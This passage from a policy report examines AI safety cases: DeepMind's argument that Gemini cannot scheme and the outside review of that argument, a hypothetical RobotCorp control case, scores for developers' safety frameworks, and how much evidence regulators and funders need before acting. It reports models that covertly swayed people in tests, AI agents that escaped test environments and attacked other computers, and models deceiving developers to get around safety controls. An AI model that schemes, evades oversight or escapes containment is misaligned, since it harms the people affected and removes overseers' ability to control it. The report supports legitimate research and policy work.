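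Despite these doubts, DeepMind described Gemini as "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming, and expected the safety case to hold for the model's immediate successors over the next four months. It did not estimate how likely each defeater was or explain why the remaining risk was acceptable.

### Four person-months of outside review

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified the case's top claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the published review includes no reply from it. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the case and making its structure so clear, which also enabled them to find so much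 to criticise.

The reviewers first had difficulty with the top claim, because DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind had described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers had to define the term themselves as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

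The scope of DeepMind's safety case was also unclear. In its diagram, DeepMind claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by any route, but its text covered only harm through scheming. The case applies to "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the case when it released Gemini or had written it only as research. They judged it by the stricter standard of a release decision, which is harsh if DeepMind meant it as research.

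DeepMind had relied on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers' best counter-example is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. The outage was severe harm by the reviewers' definition, and nobody needed exceptional stealth to cause it. Their example of Knight Capital is weaker. The trading firm lost $460 million in 45 minutes because of faulty software in 2012, which is less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold.

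DeepMind could reply that a safety case about scheming doesn't have to cover accidents. That would defend a narrower claim than the one in its diagram, and DeepMind would still need better evidence that oversight stops deliberate sabotage. It labelled its support for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper.

The reviewers weighed the test results by asking how much more likely Gemini's failures would be if a claim were true than if it were false.

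| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak |
| It does not reliably show the situational awareness that DeepMind's tasks measure | Moderate |
| It lacks the situational awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak |

The reviewers did not publish numbers, because the probabilities would have been subjective and the tests overlap. An invented example shows how the same result can support one claim much better than another. Suppose a model that lacks an ability fails a test 95% of the time, and a model that would show the ability on such tasks fails 15% of the time. A failure then raises a 50% belief that the model can't do such tasks to 86%. But suppose a model that would have the ability in real use fails the same test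 60% of the time, because in real use it would get help that the test doesn't provide. A failure then raises a 50% belief that the model lacks the ability in real use to only 61%.

The marks were low partly because nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness measured essentially the same skill, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim, and two others were weak evidence against it. In one of the tests that counted against the claim, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. DeepMind also mostly tested the model on its own, but staff would use it with tools, stored memory and other software that could supply information it lacked in the tests.

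The review has its own weaknesses. Some of the reviewers had never worked on a safety case before. Another, Robin Bloomfield, helped to develop Assurance 2.0, the method the team applied, so some of the complaints about format are only that DeepMind didn't follow that method's conventions. The reviewers also set out to show that the system was unsafe, which they recommend to counter a safety case author's bias, but the number of faults they found therefore doesn't measure how dangerous Gemini was. They attribute the gaps more to the state of the field than to DeepMind.

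The reviewers of the Gemini case name METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports as the closest comparison to their own work. METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by its models in October 2025, and its report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. The Gemini reviewers say that, unlike METR, they had little contact with the developer. With more contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked DeepMind for a description of the whole system. Instead they spent time building one themselves. Their description had eleven components, and DeepMind's tests covered only the language model. However, reviewers who work closely with a developer may be reluctant to criticise it if they need its cooperation next time.

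### A 1-in-10,000 target with no derivation

In August 2026, some of the same people tried to build on DeepMind's case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They invented a company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants to use Gemini 2.5 to write some of its software. The top claim in their safety case for RobotCorp is that the probability of the AI causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is less than 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

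The authors include the target itself in their table of 18 defeaters, noting that nobody derived the figure of 1 in 10,000 or assessed how confident RobotCorp should be of meeting it. They rate this problem as moderate and leave it open. They deserve credit for listing it, since a reader could easily assume that such a precise number had been calculated.

Deriving the target would start with deciding how much harm is tolerable. Feakins and colleagues explain that in established industries, the regulators, users and developers affected have to decide how much risk they will accept. British rules also expect the owner of a risk to keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. These decisions depend on how many people face the risk. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per quarter, one company would cause unacceptable harm about once in 2,500 years. If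 1,000 companies each ran the same risk, one of them would cause such harm every two and a half years on average.

The target should also depend on the severity of the harm. RobotCorp uses the same figure for a financial loss, one death and a hundred deaths, whereas Clymer and colleagues recommend lower thresholds for worse outcomes. Their example threshold of 0.1%, for a catastrophe that might kill thousands, is ten times RobotCorp's limit for a single death. They give it only as an illustration, but the comparison shows how arbitrary such figures are until someone connects them to a judgement about how much harm is tolerable.

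RobotCorp must then divide the total among the ways that harm could happen. Barrett and colleagues allow 1 in 20,000 for harm involving human malice and 1 in 20,000 for everything else. They split the second figure equally between mistakes and scheming, at 1 in 40,000 each. They give no reason for either equal split. Scheming could cause harm through the robots' software or through RobotCorp's other systems. They say they haven't yet divided the scheming allowance between these routes, but their claim about the robots' software already uses the full 1 in 40,000, which leaves nothing for the other systems.

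RobotCorp must then work out how reliable each safeguard has to be. Its case assumes that the model is misaligned. If the model is certain to try to cause harm once, the safeguards may all fail together no more than once in 40,000 attempts. Two independent safeguards could then each fail no more than once in 200 attempts. By the zero-failure bound, RobotCorp would need about 600 clean tests of each one, or about 120,000 clean tests of the pair if it couldn't show that they fail independently. If it had good evidence that the chance of the model trying was only 1%, each safeguard could fail once in 20 attempts, and RobotCorp would need only 60 clean tests of each. The assumption about the model's aims therefore changes the amount of testing needed tenfold, even with independent safeguards.

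RobotCorp would also have to account for mistakes in the argument. If there is a 1% chance that the case contains a fatal error, and a 1% chance of harm when it does, such errors contribute a risk of 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. That is the entire risk the target allows, which leaves no room for the risks the case describes. Meeting such a low target therefore requires very high confidence in the reasoning, which more testing of the safeguards can't provide.

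Barrett and colleagues had gathered none of the evidence for RobotCorp's new safeguards, and they do not claim that their safety case is complete. They changed the decision the case was meant to support from whether to use the AI to whether to fund more work on controls.

DeepMind's safety case was little help to RobotCorp. Its threshold for harm, as the reviewers had defined it, was a hundred times higher in money than RobotCorp's, and it left several defeaters unanswered. It also relied on Google's oversight, which a customer doesn't get with the model. Barrett and colleagues conclude that DeepMind's inability argument was really a control argument. They want AI developers to give customers a list of known faults and the conditions for safe use, as component makers in other industries do.

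### Scoring the developers' safety policies

A developer could derive a risk target from its own published policy if the policy specified how much risk the developer would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A policy that combined the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54%, so many developers could improve a great deal by copying one another.

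Risk modelling scores matter most for safety cases, because a developer can't argue that every route to harm is closed without first describing the routes. Meta scored 41%, xAI scored 31%, and the others scored between 4% and 29%. Meta's policy gives a concrete scenario for each catastrophe it wants to prevent, and xAI's lists five steps someone might take to make a biological or chemical weapon using AI. No developer published the probability or severity of its scenarios.

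None of the twelve policies expresses acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but does not say what probability of such harm it would accept. The policies also set no measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. They therefore provide no starting point for deriving a figure like RobotCorp's.

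Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, which are only a rough guide to what companies do. xAI came second on risk modelling and had promised in its policy to share test results, but it released its Grok 4 model without the usual safety documentation. DeepMind got no credit for its published safety case because the study excluded research papers. The scores also predate the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in February 2026. The study isn't fully independent of the review of DeepMind's case, since Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI co-wrote both.

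### Do safety cases discipline judgement or confirm it?

Critics of safety cases worry that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will find reasons to believe it. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has warned that safety cases often leave out important dangers and that assessors may not notice. Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the crash of a British military Nimrod aircraft, had a similar concern and proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which direct attention to how a system might fail.

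Clymer and colleagues apply this idea to AI, proposing that independent experts write a risk case alongside the developer's safety case so that a regulator hears both sides, as a court would. Feakins and colleagues object that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and that authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. But the team that reviewed Gemini's safety case did something very similar. It wrote three "counter-cases", which challenged DeepMind's reliance on behavioural tests, on human oversight, and on evidence about the product without evidence about the organisation behind it. These produced some of the review's most useful objections, which is a reason to try the method even though the Ministry of Defence rejected it.

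The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raises a more basic objection. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues largely accept this as a criticism of current practice in AI, where developers tend to write the case once the model exists. Engineers call a safety case "paper safety" when it merely approves a decision already made. An aircraft is safe because of choices engineers made throughout its design, and a test record without crashes is only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues therefore want AI developers to start the safety case before training and keep revising it after release.

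The RobotCorp exercise gives this view some support. The team first planned to let the whole company use Gemini. After finding defeaters they couldn't answer, they restricted it to product developers, gave the robots physical limits that software can't override, and postponed the decision to deploy. The safety case changed the system because the team wrote it early enough. But RobotCorp is imaginary and has no launch date or competitors, so the exercise can't show whether a real developer would have accepted the same delay.

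Some evidence also suggests that the formal structure adds less than its advocates think. Before the structured review of DeepMind's case, each team member read the case and wrote down their doubts. The combined lists already included many of the review's findings, and people with more experience of AI and safety engineering found more of the problems. Several experienced people reading separately might therefore have caught much of what four person-months of work caught. However, the readers had studied the formal method the week before, so this wasn't a clean comparison.

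The risk of false reassurance grows when AI can write the safety case, because a model can produce a long, coherent argument that nobody at the company understands. Barrett and colleagues propose that whoever makes the decision should first have to show that they understand the case, for example by defending it without AI help or predicting how the conclusion would change if one piece of evidence were weaker. They designed such tests but have not yet tried them on anyone.

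Researchers could settle part of this dispute with an experiment. They could plant known errors in the evidence for a model's safety, give some reviewers a structured safety case and others an ordinary report with the same content, and count the errors found and false alarms in each group. In another version, the reviewers could also write a risk case. The results would show whether the format helps people find mistakes, but not whether a developer would delay a release because of those mistakes. Most of the policies that Stelling and colleagues scored do not make clear who has the power to delay one.

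## How much evidence to require before acting

Anyone with the power to delay a release, pass a law or fund a safeguard has to decide how much evidence to require first. Doctors prescribed encainide on too little evidence, and some of their patients died. But a regulator who requires too much may still be waiting for it when the harm occurs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this an "evidence dilemma", because AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks is often slow to emerge.

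### The case for evidence first

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have made the largest AI developers undergo outside audits, build a "kill switch" and face clearer liability for harm, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal" policies need a high standard of evidence, because a major law passed without a clear understanding of the risk could do more harm than good.

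They most wanted evidence about marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people can already do with existing technology such as search engines. Marginal risk is the right quantity for judging a restriction on AI, and the Active Site trial, with its internet-only control group, measured something close to it.

Bommasani and colleagues also proposed a blueprint that would match possible developments, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. People who disagree about whether a danger will appear could still agree on what to do if it does. The hard part is writing conditions clear enough that people can tell whether they have been met, as Anthropic found with the capability thresholds in its safety policy.

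Acting early can also make things worse. Arvind Narayanan, who signed the 2024 call, and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that licences and bans on openly available models would concentrate AI in a few companies. A flaw in one model could then affect every product built on it, and fewer outside researchers could study the models closely. They prefer resilience, meaning defences that don't depend on predicting what AI will do. Restricting access to dangerous biological materials, for instance, hinders attackers whether or not they use AI. Such measures need less evidence about AI because they are useful either way, but they are little help against a harm that leaves no chance to recover.

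### The case against a high standard

In early 2025 the AI researchers Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued that a high standard of evidence can delay protection and lead regulators to neglect some risks systematically. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to postpone regulation. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, makes the same case for a general audience and quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

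Companies also control much of the evidence. Casper and his co-authors point out that Ford lost a court case in 1981 after its staff had documented a danger, and that lawyers advise companies to avoid creating such documents. Unless the law requires records, a company that looks for dangers takes on a legal risk that its rivals can avoid by not looking. Academics are not fully independent either. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them.

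The tobacco comparison is weaker than it looks because the tobacco companies were disputing evidence that already existed. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, but there is no comparable evidence yet for the gravest AI harms. Hiscott also concedes that some AI leaders themselves publicise the dangers, though perhaps to gain influence over their own regulation.

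The ozone layer, which Casper and his co-authors also mention, is a closer match. Chemists predicted in 1974 that certain gases would destroy ozone, and the United States banned most of their use in aerosol cans in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. But the chemists could reason from a well-understood reaction, and nobody has an equally reliable theory of how people might lose control of AI.

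Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. They argue that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

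They list 15 such measures, including public AI institutes, registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the EU had adopted 14 of the 15 at least in part and the United States only one. They answer the complaint that such rules would lead to heavier ones by arguing that lawmakers would adopt heavier rules only if the new information persuaded them.

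Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule would prevent $1 billion of harm if a suspected danger is real and would achieve nothing otherwise. If the rule costs $10 million, it is worth adopting when the danger is at least 1% likely. If it costs $400 million, the danger has to be at least 40% likely. A nutrition label for AI costs much less than a ban, so it needs much less evidence to justify it.

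Even low-burden process rules can fail. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn that a broad or vague duty to report incidents could discourage companies from taking part or overwhelm regulators with poor data. They would start by requiring reports of a few narrowly defined, severe events and keep other reporting voluntary. Reading the reports also takes staff, and the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of only $10 million in 2024.

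### What California has done since

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) kept the emphasis on marginal risk but argued that evidence includes predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as well as observed harms. They wrote that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive harm. They also recommended whistleblower protections, outside evaluation and incident reports, much as Casper and colleagues had. By mid-2025 the two sides largely agreed about process rules but still disagreed about how much evidence a substantive rule needs.

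California then passed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), large developers must publish their safety frameworks and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. All developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as an attempt to ease the evidence dilemma by generating evidence for later policies.

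The law's reporting rule has a gap where evidence is most needed. It covers cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, but otherwise it mostly covers incidents that have already caused death, injury or catastrophe, so it produces few reports of near misses. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations' computers. Jefferson Public Radio reports that advocates want a lower threshold to cover incidents like these.

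The attacks changed Newsom's mind about several measures he had vetoed. In November 2026, a panel he had convened recommended compulsory independent testing and 48-hour reporting of a wider range of incidents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Supporters of waiting can argue that the evidence arrived before any catastrophe and the state responded, while critics can argue that California lost two years and that the warning could have been worse.

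The panel proposes different standards of evidence for different actions. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials could order an immediate shutdown only with "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control. The state could cap the use of AI to develop new AI, but only once that use created a material risk of catastrophe. In AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign group argues that lawmakers should impose the cap now, because by the time the danger is clear it may be too late. None of these proposals is law yet.

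Some evidence may never be available. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, such as strategic deception and the ability to self-replicate. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. They found that none of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the laboratory. They argue that researchers may be unable to get such grounds responsibly for the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic test of whether an AI system can escape and copy itself could cause the harm it was meant to study.

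Uuk and colleagues, who graded studies covering only models released by mid-2025, conclude that regulators should not hold every type of risk to the same standard of evidence. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. Under their approach, people could excuse any frightening claim from scrutiny by calling it untestable. A reasonable compromise is to require the best evidence that researchers can collect safely, which for loss of control includes tests of the early links in the causal chain.

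### Expected value and tiny probabilities

A funder who maximises expected value doesn't need a minimum standard of evidence. The funder assigns a lower probability of success to a project when the evidence for it is weak, then chooses whichever project has the highest expected value. Under this rule, the funder never ignores a danger merely because the evidence is incomplete. Over many independent grants, the rule is also likely to do more good in total than any other. That advantage over other rules is smaller for AI catastrophes, because the value of hundreds of grants may depend on one event that happens at most once.

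The main objection to maximizing expected value is that tiny probabilities of vast gains outweigh smaller gains that are certain, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10 million billion future lives is worth 10,000 lives in expectation, so the rule ranks it above saving 1,000 people for certain.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown how hard it is to avoid favoring tiny chances of enormous benefits. Suppose someone can either save 1,000 lives for certain or take a 99% chance of saving 10,000. Most people would take the chance. Suppose they can then repeat the swap, each time multiplying the lives by ten and the probability by 0.99. Every step looks like an improvement, but after 2,000 steps they have given up 1,000 certain lives for about a 1 in 540 million chance of saving vastly more. To stop before then, they must turn down a chance to save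 ten times as many lives because the probability is 1% lower.

A funder who rejects every grant whose chance of preventing harm is below a cutoff, such as 1 in 10,000, can end up rejecting a programme that will probably succeed. The hypothetical $2 million grant from the start of the report lowers the probability of a harm by about 1 in 11,000, so this cutoff would rule it out. But 10,000 such grants, each against a separate danger, would have about a 59% chance of preventing at least one harm.

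Defenders of AI safety spending reply that their probabilities aren't too small to act on. At American death rates, a ten-mile drive carries roughly a 1 in 9 million risk of death, and people still sensibly wear seat belts. The grant's probability of 1 in 11,000 is about 800 times as large. The comparison shows that small probabilities can be worth acting on, but the grant's figure comes from multiplying guesses rather than from counting deaths, as the driving figure does.

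Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, proposed an adjustment for this in 2011. He treats a cost-effectiveness estimate as a noisy measurement and combines it with a prior belief about how well similar projects do. With everything measured in powers of ten:

Adjusted estimate = prior + (estimate − prior) × Vₚ ÷ (Vₚ + Vₑ)

Here Vₚ is the variance among similar projects and Vₑ is the variance of the estimate's error. Suppose similar projects typically return $1 of benefit per dollar, give or take a factor of about three, and a model of a new project gives an estimate of $1,000. The adjusted estimate is about $4 if the model's typical error is a factor of 10, and about $1.50 if it is a factor of 100.

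When an estimate is adjusted toward a prior, an enormous estimate from a weak model hardly affects the decision. But nobody has a record of AI safety projects from which to derive the prior. A believer in hits-based giving, who expects a few projects to be worth thousands of times the average, would also reduce the estimate far less.

### When even the sign is unknown

The philosopher Hilary Greaves raised a different problem in 2016. Holding a door for a stranger may change whom they meet and which children are later born, with enormous effects over centuries. Nobody has any reason to expect these effects to be good rather than bad, so they cancel out in the expected-value calculation. Greaves argues that cases of what she calls complex cluelessness are harder, because there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no principled way to weigh them.

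Training models with human feedback may have either helped or harmed safety overall, since it taught them to refuse dangerous requests but also helped make them commercially attractive. Suppose the harm would be as large as the benefit, and a funder cannot justify any particular probability of benefit between 40% and 70%. The expected effect then lies between −0.2 and +0.4 times the size of the benefit. A funder who won't choose a single probability within that range can't use the expected-value rule to decide whether to act.

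A funder who goes ahead using the midpoint, 55%, has no reason to prefer it to 45%, which would lead to the opposite decision. One reply is that people have to act, and whatever they do implies some probability, but that isn't a reason to choose 55%.

Keeping the money also has unknown long-run effects, so cluelessness isn't an argument for doing nothing, but this doesn't give us a reason to make the grant either. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has argued that on Greaves's view we may have no more reason to give to malaria prevention than to a charity that grants wishes to sick children.

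Cluelessness affects some projects more than others. An incident-reporting system could make AI more dangerous in few obvious ways, whereas a training method that makes models more useful could do so in at least one major way. A funder who can't estimate either effect precisely can still prefer the project with fewer plausible routes to serious harm.

### How large must the harm be?

Break-even analysis avoids putting a value on the harm in advance. Instead, it asks how large the harm would have to be for the spending to pay:

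Break-even harm = cost ÷ reduction in probability

The $2 million grant, with an estimated 0.00009 chance of preventing the harm, breaks even if the harm would cost about $22 billion ($2 million ÷ 0.00009). If the funder's estimate for each of the five links was 1.5 times its true value, the break-even figure rises to about $169 billion. At $13 million per life, close to what US agencies use, these amounts correspond to about 1,700 and 13,000 deaths.

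The result is easier to argue about than an expected value. SB 53 counts an incident as catastrophic if it involves, among other things, at least 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. If the funder is concerned about a $1 billion harm, the grant isn't worth making, because it would have to lower the probability of that harm by 1 in 500, about 22 times the estimated reduction. If the funder is concerned about a pandemic that would kill a million people, the grant is worth making even with the pessimistic figures.

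When US agencies can't quantify a rule's benefits, the White House's guidance on regulatory analysis, Circular A-4, tells them to ask how small those benefits could be before the rule stopped being worthwhile. In 2012 the Justice Department issued standards to reduce sexual abuse in prisons but could not predict how much abuse they would prevent. It estimated that full compliance would cost about $470 million a year, and that this would be justified if the standards spared about 1,700 people a year from abuse, less than 1% of the estimated number of victims. Few people would doubt that serious reforms could achieve that.

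The prison example worked because surveys had already shown how common the abuse was. Terrorism is more like AI in that its frequency is harder to establish, and the Department of Homeland Security has used break-even analysis for several security rules. For example, if a measure costs $100 million a year and an attack would cost $5 billion, the measure must prevent one attack every 50 years to break even. Officials must then judge whether that is believable. Cass Sunstein, who once led the White House office that reviews regulations, has argued that the method is most useful when agencies can put at least a lower or upper bound on the missing quantity.

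Break-even analysis still relies on guesswork, because the reduction in probability comes from the same five links. Raising the estimate for each link by 50% would lower the break-even harm from $22 billion to about $3 billion. But the method does show when such disagreements don't affect the decision. Anyone who expects trillions of dollars in damage would fund the grant at either figure.

A break-even test is almost useless for extinction. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $13 million, a $2 million grant breaks even by lowering the risk by 1 in 52 billion. Nobody could tell whether a grant achieves that, so nearly every proposal passes, and the funder is again betting on tiny probabilities. A limited budget makes the test stricter. If the next-best grant produces $10 of benefit per dollar, the $2 million grant must produce at least $20 million of benefit. If it lowers the risk by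 1 in 11,100, the harm has to be at least $222 billion.

### Is a study worth buying?

A funder who is unsure can also pay for more research. In decision theory, a study's value to a funder comes from the chance that its result will change a decision. A funder who would support the same projects whether the risk of extinction is 5% or 10% therefore has no use for another survey to establish which is right.

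Suppose a funder plans a $10 million programme and could first buy a $200,000 study, with a 30% chance of a result that would redirect the money. Suppose also that in those cases the programme does half as much good per dollar as the best alternative. Redirecting the whole budget then gains the equivalent of $5 million:

Net value = 0.3 × $5 million − $0.2 million = $1.3 million

The study would be worth buying even if the chance of redirecting the money were only a little over 4%. Even if a third of the results that redirect the money are mistaken, and each mistake loses as much as a correct result gains, the net value is still $300,000.

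People who think powerful AI is close often object that there is no time for evaluation. One way to test this objection is to apply the Center for AI Safety's 20% annual discount on later research. The table assumes that the funder spends the budget evenly over two years. It compares waiting for the study's result before starting the programme with starting immediately and redirecting any remaining budget when the result arrives. Each figure is the gain or loss compared with running the programme without a study.

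| Time until the result | Wait, then spend | Start now, redirect the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | +$0.3 million | +$0.9 million |
| 12 months | −$0.7 million | +$0.5 million |

Urgency is therefore a good reason not to wait a year for the result, but not a good reason to skip the study. Waiting is worthwhile only if the result takes less than about eight months. If the programme starts immediately, the study is worth funding as long as at least roughly 13% of the money is still uncommitted when the result arrives. The same applies to a retrospective study of MATS applicants, whatever the drawbacks of randomising admissions.

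The objection is strongest for short programmes. If the funder will spend everything within four months, a six-month study can't help that programme, although it may improve the next one. A higher discount rate also shortens how long it is worth waiting for evidence.

The 30% is itself a guess, and funders may overestimate their willingness to change course. Before funding the study, they can write down which result would lead them to move the money and where they would move it. If they can't name such a result, they should spend the $200,000 on the programme.
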